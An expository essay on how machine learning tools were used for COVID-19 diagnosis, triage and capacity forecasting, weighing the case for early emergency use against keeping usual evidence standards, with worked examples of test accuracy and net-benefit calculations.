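# Machine learning in the COVID-19 response: how well it worked, whom it harmed, and how ethics and safety should be handled in an emergency

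## The tools, the emergency and the terms needed to judge them

COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, spread around the world in the first months of 2020. Hospitals, governments and companies responded in part with machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples to predict an outcome for a new case. For example, a model trained on several thousand chest scans with known diagnoses can estimate the probability that a new scan shows COVID-19. During 2020 and 2021, people used such models to diagnose patients, rank them by risk and forecast how many would need a hospital bed. Many of the models went into use before anyone had tested them properly. Doctors, ethicists and regulators still disagree about whether the emergency justified this.

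### The shortages of early 2020

The World Health Organization's timeline (WHO, 2020) begins on 31 December 2019, when the agency's office in China picked up a notice from the Wuhan health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". On 13 January, WHO published a first protocol for an RT-PCR assay, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. On 30 January, with 98 cases and no deaths outside China, it declared an international public health emergency. It called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March and reported more than a million confirmed cases on 4 April.

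Many countries could not test enough people. WHO issued advice on 21 March for member states short of testing capacity. In the following week, investigators from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) telephoned administrators at 323 hospitals, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* records severe shortages of testing supplies and long waits for results. Computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to picture the lungs in slices, offered an alternative when tests were scarce. *Using Information Technology to Manage the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an account of Chinese practice, gives two reasons for having software read the scans. RT-PCR tests missed some patients who had the disease, and they took about two hours, whereas the software could find lesions within two minutes. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, accepted signs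 of pneumonia on a scan as grounds for a diagnosis, and thousands of patients queued for CT. *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* reports that the province then counted 14,840 new cases for 13 February, 13,332 of them clinical diagnoses.

Beds ran out too, most visibly in northern Italy. Lombardy, a region of about 10 million people, had some 720 intensive care beds before the crisis, and 85–90% of them were full in an ordinary winter (Molinari, Pistoia and Antonelli, 2020, *SARS-CoV-2*), which left roughly 70 to 110 free. By late March the region had 1,236 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, in beds that hospitals had largely improvised. The Italian society of intensive care doctors had already issued recommendations on 6 March for triage, which means deciding who is treated first, or at all, when care is scarce. *Clinical ethics recommendations for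 the allocation of intensive care treatments* (Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, 2020) sets out the principle that, once intensive care is completely full, doctors should favour patients with a much greater probability of survival rather than go by "first come, first served". Although the recommendations do not mention software, applying such a rule requires a prediction for every patient, which a risk score supplies.

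Knowledge of the disease was also scarce. In mid-January WHO was still relaying the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people; by 2 April it was reporting transmission from people who had no symptoms yet. Doctors had few past cases to go by, which made machine learning attractive as a way to find patterns but also left it very little data to learn from.

### Diagnosis, triage and forecasting

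For diagnosis, the European Commission paid to install software to read CT scans in 10 hospitals in nine countries, and covered the cost for a year. According to the Commission's *Using AI to fast and effectively diagnose COVID-19 in hospitals*, the software checks every patient's chest scan, whatever the reason for the scan, measuring lung density and "ground-glass" opacities, the hazy patches typical of COVID-19 pneumonia. If it finds them, it raises an alert in under a minute, and a radiologist reads that scan ahead of the others. The Commission expected the hospitals' experience to provide evidence on how well such tools work. InferVision, a maker of imaging software, has identified the product as its own and dates its use to April 2020.

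The best-known triage tool was the Epic Deterioration Index, from Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records. The index combines age, vital signs, laboratory results and other chart data into a score from 0 to 100, meant to show who may soon need intensive care. More than 100 US hospitals had it, according to *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), and the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. The index was not designed for COVID-19 patients, but Epic (2020) announced on 18 May that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 of them. Michigan Medicine, a hospital system, expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. Its managers adopted the index while deciding whom to send to a field hospital in an indoor running track.

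Forecasting had the most elaborate machinery. The COVID-19 Capacity Planning and Analysis System (CPAS) came from university researchers working with NHS Digital, the data agency of England's health service, and it predicted demand for intensive care at the level of the patient, the hospital, the region and the country. Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *CPAS*, explain the steps:

1. One part of the system forecasts daily admissions at each hospital. It starts from a standard epidemic model, a set of equations that move people from susceptible to exposed to infectious and then to hospital or recovery, and it infers the rate of contact between people from Google's data on their movements.
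2. Another part estimates each patient's chance of entering intensive care on each of the 30 days after admission.
3. A simulator joins the two. It creates a virtual group of patients to match the forecast admissions, draws an outcome for each from the estimated risks, and adds up the beds they would fill.

The user can change the assumption about future movement, to see what easing a lockdown might do to the number of beds.

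Hospitals built some of these tools themselves and developed others with vendors. The Cleveland Clinic used the records of more than 11,000 patients to predict who would test positive while tests were scarce, and Mount Sinai in New York built a diagnostic tool from CT scans and patient data. The University of Minnesota worked with the vendor Epic on a chest X-ray model. Canada's government also signed a contract for an early warning system with BlueDot, a company that scans news and flight data for outbreaks (Laudanski, Shea and colleagues, 2020, *What Can COVID-19 Teach Us about Using AI in Pandemics?*). King's College London described an EU-funded European project that was offering the CT program icolung free to 800 hospitals.

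Use of these tools in hospitals was far from universal. In early 2021, Reuter contacted 80 American hospitals for *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. Of the 26 that answered, 12 had used machine learning or some automated decision system in their pandemic response. Duke Health and UC San Francisco Health had chosen not to.

Normally, a clinical model takes a fairly long time to reach patients. Its developers choose an outcome to predict, then gather patient records and link them across databases, which is often the slowest part. They train the model on some of the records and test it on the rest. Other researchers then test it elsewhere. A hospital that wants to adopt it checks it on its own patients, which takes weeks or months and hundreds of cases, according to OR Manager's *AI system used to predict decline in critically ill COVID-19 patients* (2020). If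 the software counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews it. After adoption, someone monitors its accuracy. In 2020 developers could do the technical work much faster. The CPAS team retrained all its models every day in about four hours, including linking the data. Trials on patients in other hospitals cannot be sped up in the same way, because the patients must first fall ill and then recover or die.

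### Terms for judging a model

*Sensitivity* is the share of infected people a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of uninfected people it clears. *Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kołodziejczak, Sierakowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a chest X-ray model with a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 60.5% in 5,894 patients. The model caught about four in five infected patients and wrongly flagged about two in five uninfected ones. Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging a patient. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

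The *AUROC*, or C index, summarises a model's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Qian and colleagues' seven-day predictions of death had an AUROC of 0.87 when tested, meaning that the patient who died had the higher score in 87 of 100 such pairs.

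A model can rank people well and still get the size of their risk wrong. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. If CPAS gave every COVID-19 patient exactly twice their true risk of intensive care, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital planning from these predictions would clear twice as many beds as it needed.

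*External validation* means testing a model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. Stanford's hospital spent several months doing this with Intermountain Healthcare in Salt Lake City, for a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would need a ventilator. The CPAS figure of 0.87 came from internal validation, a weaker check in which the developers repeatedly set aside a tenth of their own patients and tested the model on those. The weakest check tests a model on the same data that trained it, which *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) classes as "apparent" validation.

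*Risk of bias* is a reviewer's judgement that a study's design probably makes a model look better than it is. If developers built a COVID-19 death score using data from 60 patients and reported its accuracy on the same 60, reviewers would rate it at high risk of bias. The term does not refer to unfairness, but the two meanings of "bias" are easily confused, and Reuter's article switches from one to the other within a few paragraphs.

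*Group bias* means systematically worse predictions or decisions for one group of people than for another. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) studied 13,737 adult inpatients with all kinds of illness and found that the index that hospitals had used for COVID-19 performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

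*Dataset shift* is a change in patients, disease or practice that makes new data differ from the data a model learned from. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants and then vaccination caused it constantly. Erich Huang, Duke's chief data officer, gave this as a reason for staying out of COVID-19 modelling, because a model might suit "the conditions of last month" and fail the month after.

### One test in two places

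Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right in people whose disease status is already known. A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease, and that depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people.

| | 2% infected | 30% infected |
|---|---|---|
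| Infected people | 20 | 300 |
| Uninfected people | 980 | 700 |
| True cases flagged | 18 | 270 |
| False cases flagged | 98 | 70 |
| Infected people missed | 2 | 30 |
| Share of flagged people who are infected | 18 of 116, about 16% | 270 of 340, about 79% |

If a tool has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a share *p* of the people it screens are infected, then the share of flagged people who are infected is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

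The test is the same in both columns. At 2% prevalence, a hospital that moved everyone it flagged onto a COVID-19 ward would put about five uninfected people there for each infected one. At 30%, most flagged patients would belong on that ward, but the hospital would also send 30 infected people to ordinary wards after a negative result. A study can mislead in the same way if half the patients in its sample have COVID-19. In that sample, 90% of flagged patients will be infected, but a hospital with a smaller share of infected patients should expect a lower figure.

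Real data show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* lists studies of the Epic index in which between 6% and 74% of alarms were correct. These figures differ partly because one study used a cut-off score of 41 and the other used 69. But the study with the 74% figure also included only patients with COVID-19, 26% of whom deteriorated, so true cases were common.

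### What an emergency may relax

Hospitals and governments relaxed several standards in 2020, including those for evidence and for patient consent, or at least disclosure. Doctors who used Epic's index said they could not wait for a validation process that can take months to years, according to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, and the European Commission planned to gather part of its evidence while the CT reader was in use. Most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients when a model played a part in their care. Vergano and colleagues had called for disclosure of triage rules, arguing that patients who face stricter admission criteria should know that the criteria are exceptional.

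Most of the surveyed hospitals also did not involve patients in developing their tools. Even Wynants and colleagues, who warned against using unvalidated models, left patients and the public out of the design of their review in March 2020, citing the emergency. None of the models that the surveyed hospitals built themselves had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and most of those they took from elsewhere had not gone through any regulatory review. In many cases the law did not require such review, even without emergency authorisation, which is temporary legal permission to use a medical product before the usual evidence is complete.

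Somebody made each of these choices, though not always openly. At one hospital a committee decided, while another may have largely relied on a vendor's default setting. Varoon Mathur of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, worried that responsibility for hard decisions was shifting to the algorithms. The parties disagree about which of these safeguards (evidence, consent, consultation, review) may be loosened in an emergency, how far, and whether the doctor at the bedside, the hospital, a regulator or the affected patients should decide.

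## The case for using unproven tools early

A hospital without a prediction model still has to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. Supporters of early use argue that if every option is unproven, the hospital should choose the one that looks best, watch the results and change its approach if they are bad. This argument assumes that doctors would otherwise be largely guessing, that more patients die if hospitals wait, that hospitals can correct a tool while they use it, and that clinicians keep the final decision.

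Van der Schaar, Alaa and colleagues (2020) supply much of the material for this argument in *How artificial intelligence and machine learning can help healthcare systems respond to COVID-19*, a programme for AI in the pandemic. Their group overlaps with the developers of CPAS. They call for swift deployment of "safe and trustworthy" methods, not for skipping validation, so the full argument for using unproven tools early goes further than they do.

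### Four premises

Van der Schaar and colleagues describe doctors often deciding on admission and discharge by rules of thumb, comparing a few recent measurements with cut-off values, so "guesswork" exaggerates a little. The risk scores already in use count a patient's other illnesses or grade frailty, but they don't capture how age, particular illnesses and failing organs combine. Because the disease was only months old, they could also omit risk factors that nobody had discovered yet. Hospitals also followed different triage protocols, so two similar patients might get different care because of where they lived. Verdonk, Verdonk and Dreyfus (2020) argue in *How machine learning could be used in clinical practice during an epidemic* that doctors forced into triage by full intensive care units need help ranking patients by risk.

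But this premise is weaker than it looks. Van der Schaar and colleagues concede that crude scores "may be appropriate in the frenetic acute stages" of the epidemic, which is when the case for hurrying is strongest. They also say that AI early warning systems have proved effective in practice, but they cite two computer science papers from van der Schaar's own group, published in 2016 and 2018.

The harm from waiting is easier to see. A hospital in Lombardy that began a three-month validation on 6 March 2020, the day the Italian triage recommendations came out, would have finished in June, after the first wave. If the tool worked, the patients it could have helped in those months would have gone without it. Randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, are also slow, and they often exclude elderly people and people with other illnesses, the two groups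 that COVID-19 hit hardest. Van der Schaar and colleagues want to speed these trials up by recruiting patients in batches and using the results from each batch to decide whom to recruit next. Someone who accepts that delay kills could support faster trials like these without supporting the use of unproven tools.

They describe methods for correcting a model in use, by updating it as new batches of patients arrive and adapting it from one country to another. The median age is 40.5 years in the UK and 31.3 in Iran, so a model trained on Iranian patients would need adjusting for British ones. The daily retraining of CPAS shows that the computing is feasible. But retraining only corrects errors that appear in the records, and acting on a prediction can hide them. If a model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, and early treatment prevents it, the record looks the same as it would after a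 false alarm.

The fourth premise is that people make the decisions, with advice from software. In hospitals, van der Schaar and colleagues would have the software show clinicians each patient's changing risk. They would also require a confidence estimate with every prediction, so that doctors know which ones to trust. Clinicians would have a smaller role outside hospitals, where models would prompt people by email, phone call or text message to get tested, and would help officials choose which places to lock down.

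Companies had a commercial interest in moving quickly, but their public appeals were not always specific. COCIR, a European trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, wrote that AI could make a reliable contribution only under "the right conditions", but its summary does not name any rule that COCIR wanted relaxed. The clearest demands for speed came from doctors, such as the users of Epic's index who said they could not wait for validation.

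Some researchers go further and suggest that meeting ethical standards can make a tool less effective. El-Haddadeh, Fadlalla and Hindi (2021), in *Is There a Place for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Pandemics?*, compared the contact-tracing apps of Qatar and the United Kingdom. They conclude that Qatar's app contributed significantly to controlling the epidemic, although it met fewer of the requirements in an ethics framework for AI, while the British app had limited success. Their evidence is thin because they relied on official documents and the tone of official tweets, which cannot show how many infections an app prevented.

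### The precedent from Ebola

Medicine had already faced this problem with drugs. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, some treatments looked promising in the laboratory, but none had gone through safety and efficacy testing in people. WHO convened a panel of 12 advisers on 11 August and published their conclusion the next day in *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola virus disease (EVD)* (2014). The panel agreed that, under certain conditions, it was ethical to offer patients treatments with unknown benefits and side effects. Doctors had to obtain consent and share all their data. The panel also said there was a moral duty to test the treatments in the best trials possible under the circumstances.

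In *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, Singh (2015) argued on humanitarian grounds that regulators should permit such access when people face death or irreversible illness and have no effective "diagnostic, preventive, or therapeutic alternative". Singh too made monitoring a condition, so that early use would inform later licensing.

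WHO named its scheme "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI, to distinguish it from "compassionate use", a term with no agreed criteria. Only two of the 24 new Ebola protocols that WHO's ethics committee reviewed between August 2014 and April 2016 were for monitored emergency use, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. *Public health round-up* (2018) reports that an ethics committee in the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved five experimental Ebola drugs under MEURI in June 2018. Clinicians could choose among them, with the patient's consent and close monitoring.

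When COVID-19 came, WHO's *Off-label use of medicines for COVID-19* set similar conditions for experimental treatment outside trials. Doctors nevertheless gave unproven treatments widely and often ignored the framework. WHO published a revised version in April 2022, Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues' *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*. It has twelve conditions in four groups:

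| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Justification | There is a public health emergency; no satisfactory proven treatment exists; research cannot start immediately; at least laboratory or animal data support the treatment, and its likely benefits outweigh its risks; emergency use does not draw resources away from research or effective care |
| Oversight | A health authority and an ethics committee approve the use; safeguards keep the risks low; organisers plan how patients will move into research or ordinary care; authorities allocate scarce supplies fairly |
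| Consent | Each patient or a representative gives informed consent; authorities engage the community and do not oversell the treatment |
| Evidence | Those responsible monitor safety and efficacy, and share the data promptly |

The conditions for emergency use are strict. Mastroleo and colleagues describe it as a bridge to research and rule out using it just to supply a treatment sooner. Health workers may not waive consent. In the document's COVID-19 examples, WHO accepted monitored use of convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood. It did not accept the BCG tuberculosis vaccine, because there was no evidence that it protected against COVID-19 and diverting supplies could leave newborns unprotected against tuberculosis.

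The framework applies to drugs and biological products. It does not yet cover diagnostic products, and it leaves open whether medical devices need special rules, so it supports the early use of a scan reader or a risk score only by analogy. A hospital in March 2020 could easily have met the first two conditions. The third, that research cannot start immediately, is harder to meet with software, because a hospital can run a risk score in the background, hide the results from doctors and compare them with patients' outcomes without giving anyone an unproven treatment. Consent is another difficulty, since most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients that a model had been used in their care. The precedent therefore supports early use only under supervision, and many hospitals went well beyond that.

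### When a flagged case is worth acting on

Supporters of early use can also point out that a tool that is wrong most of the time may still do more good than harm. The reasoning goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should treat, test further or do neither.

In the simplest case, the doctor only chooses whether to act. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is real, *B* the benefit of acting on a real case and *H* the harm of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

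*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose that isolating an infected patient does nine times as much good as isolating an uninfected one does harm. Then *B* = 9, *H* = 1 and the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example with 2% prevalence, the tool passes because about 16% of the people it flagged were infected. Its 18 true alarms produce 162 units of benefit and its 98 false alarms produce 98 units of harm, for a net benefit of 64. Isolating nobody would have a net benefit of zero, and isolating all 1,000 people would do a net harm of 800.

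The result depends on the values someone chooses for *B* and *H*. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers et al., 2008) shows how to infer the ratio from a person's choices. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. With the same ratio, the COVID-19 tool fails because 16% is below the 20% threshold.

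The ratio also varies a lot between uses, so early use is much easier to defend for sorting a queue of scans than for rationing intensive care beds. When the European Commission's CT-reading tool raises a false alarm, a radiologist reads one scan too early and someone else waits a little longer. *H* is small, so a low probability is enough. If a hospital refuses a patient intensive care because a score wrongly predicts death, the mistake may kill the patient, and the threshold should be far higher.

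The rule also requires a realistic value for *p*, which an untested tool may not provide. If the specificity in the example were 80% instead of 90%, there would be 196 false alarms, and only about 8% of the flagged people would be infected. The tool would then fail even at nine to one, and a hospital relying on the developer's figures would not know this. The exact figure matters less when the stakes are very lopsided. At 99 to one the threshold is 1%, and the tool would pass even with a specificity of 50%.

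### Baricitinib

The best example of fast help from AI is baricitinib, a drug already approved for rheumatoid arthritis. In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a drug discovery company in London, began looking for existing medicines that might work against COVID-19, and they proposed baricitinib in February.

*Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's method. It used a knowledge graph, which is a database of links between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. Software extracts some of these links from scientific papers.

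1. The team added about 40,000 links from recent literature on coronaviruses.
2. They queried the graph for human proteins associated with the virus and got 556.
3. Software grouped these proteins by how they interact. The scientists studied the groups, added further material and repeated the analysis three times, until it pointed to a likely route by which the virus enters cells.
4. They then searched for approved drugs that might both block this route and calm the immune overreaction that was killing patients.

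The search produced three candidates. *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* (Richardson, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that only baricitinib looked able to block the route at ordinary doses. People steered the process throughout, and some of the key knowledge already existed. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that other researchers had found by 2016 that baricitinib strongly inhibits AAK1, one of the proteins that control this route. The system helped BenevolentAI connect that finding to COVID-19 within weeks.

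Testing baricitinib took longer. Doctors in Milan gave it to four patients, who all recovered well. *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?* (Schultz, Vera and Sinclair, 2020) cited this result and laboratory tests as grounds for placebo-controlled trials. Larger non-randomised comparisons in Italy and Spain then helped persuade the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to run such a trial. The trial, ACTT-2, gave more than 1,000 patients the antiviral remdesivir with or without baricitinib, and those who got both drugs recovered faster. The FDA then issued an emergency authorisation for the combination.

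Two more randomised trials tested baricitinib on top of standard care. COV-BARRIER, with over 1,500 patients, missed its main goal of showing that the drug stopped the disease from progressing, but deaths were 38% lower among patients who received it. In RECOVERY, with more than 8,000 patients, the death rate was 13% lower. By June 2022 WHO strongly recommended the drug. In a paper with four authors, two of whom worked at BenevolentAI, Richardson and colleagues present this as a model for future pandemics.

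It is a good model for deciding what to test. Early use in Italy also served as a bridge to a trial, much as WHO's framework intends. But one early comparison, in 83 patients, found a 71% reduction in deaths, several times what RECOVERY found. Richardson and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in RECOVERY to the other drugs patients were taking by then. Studies without randomisation can also overstate a treatment's benefit, for instance if the patients who received it were already more likely to survive.

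Other quick proposals fared worse. A different research group used its own knowledge graph to pick 41 approved drugs. Smith and colleagues looked at that list in 2021 and reported that the anti-inflammatory steroids on it had shown some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. They knew of no randomised COVID-19 trials for the rest.

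## The case for keeping the usual standard of evidence

By 9 April 2020, researchers had planned or started 689 trials of ways to treat or prevent COVID-19. Half of them aimed to enrol 120 patients or fewer, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, and 110 of the trials tested hydroxychloroquine. Only 35 had finished by the middle of the year.

The ethicists Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University and Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University objected to this kind of hurry in "Against pandemic research exceptionalism", which *Science* published on 23 April. By exceptionalism they mean making exceptions to established standards of research design, ethics and reporting. They accept that a pandemic makes research harder to run, but it does not make a drug any easier to evaluate. Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, quotes them as saying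 that urgency and scarcity "heighten the responsibility" of researchers and funders to coordinate their work. Kimmelman had expected the usual weaknesses of medical research to get worse in the pandemic. In comments for Contagion's *COVID-19 Is No Time to Sacrifice Research Integrity* (2020), he said he was struck by how willing people were to excuse them.

### What London and Kimmelman reject

Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* disputes three assumptions, including that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. A weak study hinders the stronger ones that follow. Patients who have heard that a drug works may refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, which delays a reliable answer. Kimmelman adds that many treatments, arguably most, look promising in small early reports but prove useless or unsafe. Large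 studies can also be unreliable if nobody has checked the data. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of almost 100,000 patients, published in the *Lancet* in May 2020, that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. Its authors retracted it on 4 June because of doubts about the data.

Doctors may also feel that randomising patients, or giving some a placebo, conflicts with the duty to care for them. London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, replies that when medical knowledge is uncertain, this duty brings a duty to learn, since a doctor who acts on experience and good intentions can still give care that does nothing or does harm. In an earlier paper, London defended international guidelines that oppose widespread emergency use of unproven treatments without adequate data on patient outcomes. Critics had argued during the 2014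 Ebola outbreak that desperately ill people have a moral right to try such treatments.

The last assumption is that researchers and their sponsors may organise studies more or less as they like. London and Kimmelman regard evidence as a public good because hospitals and governments everywhere rely on it. They pointed to more than 18 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine in North America, enrolling over 75,000 patients in total. These trials competed for patients and made a misleading result more likely. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, it has about a 60% chance of looking effective in at least one of 18. London and Kimmelman would rather combine trials. Testing five drugs in separate trials takes ten groups of patients, whereas one trial with a shared comparison group needs six.

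### How much of the research was wasted

Kimmelman later helped to test the charge of waste in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022), which checked 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 for duplication, sound design and adequate recruitment. Of the 194 trials to which all three checks applied, 29.9% passed all three.

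Exact duplication was rare. Only 4.1% of the trials matched an earlier one on every feature the team compared. Another 13.6% differed only in their main outcome, sometimes trivially, as when one trial measured the time to death and another the death rate. By a looser definition, which the team added afterwards, 81.9% were similar in treatment, patients, type and phase. So many researchers did study the same questions, although some repetition is useful for checking results.

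Design was a bigger problem, with 118 of the 210 later-phase trials falling short. Of those, 110 lacked double-blinding, so patients or doctors could know who was getting the drug. This matters less when the outcome is death, which is hard to misjudge, so the standard behind the 29.9% figure may be somewhat too strict. Small trials are harder to excuse, because patients take a risk for a result that would probably miss a useful drug. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites an analysis of 200 randomised American trials, in which the late-phase ones had less than a 25% chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth.

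### From drugs to prediction models

London and Kimmelman set five conditions that research must meet to be worth doing. They had drugs and vaccines in mind, but each condition has a counterpart for a prediction model.

| Condition | For a drug trial | For a prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | It fills a real gap in the evidence and tests one of the most promising options | It predicts something that would change a patient's care, and no existing model does this well enough |
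| Rigorous design | It has a valid comparison group | Someone tests it on patients like those it will be used for |
| Analytical integrity | Researchers register their analysis in advance and keep to it | Developers fix the model and its cut-off before they see the test results |
| Complete reporting | Researchers publish all the planned results promptly | Developers publish calibration and errors along with the best figure |
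| Feasibility | It can recruit enough patients and finish while the answer is still useful | Enough patients have the outcome, and results arrive before the disease or its treatment changes |

The argument about waste applies less well to machine learning. A patient who joins one drug trial often cannot join another, but any number of teams can train models on the same records. These teams do use up the time of the people who link the data, review the papers and install the software. In their final count, Wynants and colleagues found 381 new models for COVID-19 prognosis and 225 external validations. With so many models, the best published result may be due to chance.

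The usual standard of evidence for medical AI was low even in ordinary times. London cites a study of 130 FDA-approved AI devices, all but four of which seem to have been evaluated only retrospectively, on existing records. Applying London and Kimmelman's conditions to software would therefore have required more than most hospitals were used to.

A published accuracy figure measures how well a model did on one set of patients. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that across 77 imaging studies, performance fell by 6% on average when researchers tested the software on outside data, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites another review, in which 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data and 24% did worse by more than a tenth.

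A summary figure can hide a serious drop in performance. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes software that looks for lesions in images from a swallowed capsule camera. Its AUROC fell from 0.998 in internal testing to 0.922 in external testing, which is still high. But its specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%, so the share of normal images it wrongly flagged rose from 1.3% to 24%.

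In *From Hume to Wuhan*, Vega (2021) connects such failures to the problem of induction, the philosopher David Hume's point that past cases cannot guarantee what the next one will be like. Many X-ray models for COVID-19 assign probabilities to a few diagnoses, and those probabilities must add up to one. A model trained only on COVID-19 and healthy lungs must therefore classify a patient with tuberculosis as one or the other. Its published specificity measures how well it classifies healthy people, but many of the uninfected patients on a ward have some other lung disease.

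Vega concludes that models of this kind are unfit for clinical use, however accurate they look. That seems too strong, because a hospital could find out how often the problem arises by testing a model on its real mix of patients. Hume's doubt also applies to well-tested models, so a hospital can't use it to decide which ones to trust.

### When the reported specificity is wrong

The tool in the earlier isolation example had a reported sensitivity and specificity of 90%. When its true specificity was 80%, the share of its alarms that were correct fell below the hospital's 10% threshold at 2% prevalence. If a correct isolation is worth nine units and a mistaken one does one unit of harm, its 18 true alarms produce 162 units of benefit and its 196 false alarms produce 196 units of harm. A hospital that trusted the published specificity would expect a net gain of 64 units but get a net loss of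 34.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, give a general formula for this. If *p* is the share of people infected, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *z* the threshold, the net benefit per person is

*ps* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) × *z* / (1 − *z*),

where one unit is the value of one correct isolation. With the figures above, the result reaches zero at a specificity of about 83.5%. If specificity fell by 6%, the average loss of performance in the radiology studies, the tool would be barely worth using. A slightly bigger fall would make it harmful.

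How much the error matters depends on how common the disease is. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people, again on the nine-to-one scale.

| Policy | 2% infected | 30% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate everybody | −800 | 2,000 |
| Use the tool, specificity 90% | 64 | 2,360 |
| Use the tool, specificity 80% | −34 | 2,290 |

At the height of a wave, the tool is worth using in either case if the hospital has room to isolate everyone the tool flags. When few people are infected, whether it is worth using depends on a number that only proper testing can provide.

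Even a correct prediction helps patients only if it leads to care that works, and that needs evidence too. London gives the example of tobacco-stained fingers, which predict lung cancer, though cleaning them does not prevent it. London also cites a review of 65 randomised trials in which two-fifths of the prediction tools that had performed well in earlier studies brought no clinical benefit over routine treatment. Isolating an infected patient can protect others straight away, whereas a score that predicted deterioration in March 2020 could lead to closer monitoring or intensive care but not to a drug of proven benefit, because trials of baricitinib and the other candidates had yet to report.

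### Delay, low stakes and the alternative of no tool

Supporters of early use can rightly answer that doing without a tool is also an untested policy. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare every model with treating everyone and with treating no one, and they set the value of treating no one at zero. This zero is a baseline for the arithmetic, and in the isolation example it represents leaving 20 infected people on ordinary wards. In practice the alternative to a tool is usually a doctor's judgement, which nobody had tested on COVID-19 either, though the trials that London cites suggest that routine care is often as good as a tool.

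Sadatsafavi and colleagues also hold that a hospital should decide whether to adopt a model by its expected benefit alone, and use uncertainty about the model only to decide whether more research is worthwhile. If a hospital thinks that specificities of 90% and 80% are equally likely, then at 2% prevalence the tool has an expected benefit of 15 units per 1,000 people, the average of 64 (at 90%) and −34 (at 80%). This is better than isolating nobody, which has a benefit of 0. If the hospital could learn the true specificity first, it would use the tool only if the specificity was 90%, and the expected benefit would be 32 units. Perfect information would therefore be worth 17 units.

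This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for certainty, but the hospital still has to estimate how likely the tool is to be worse than advertised. Solbakk and colleagues distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from strict uncertainty, where they don't. A hospital with a new, untested tool is closer to strict uncertainty, and 50–50 odds would be largely a guess. If the hospital thought the lower specificity was more than about 65% likely, it should not use the tool.

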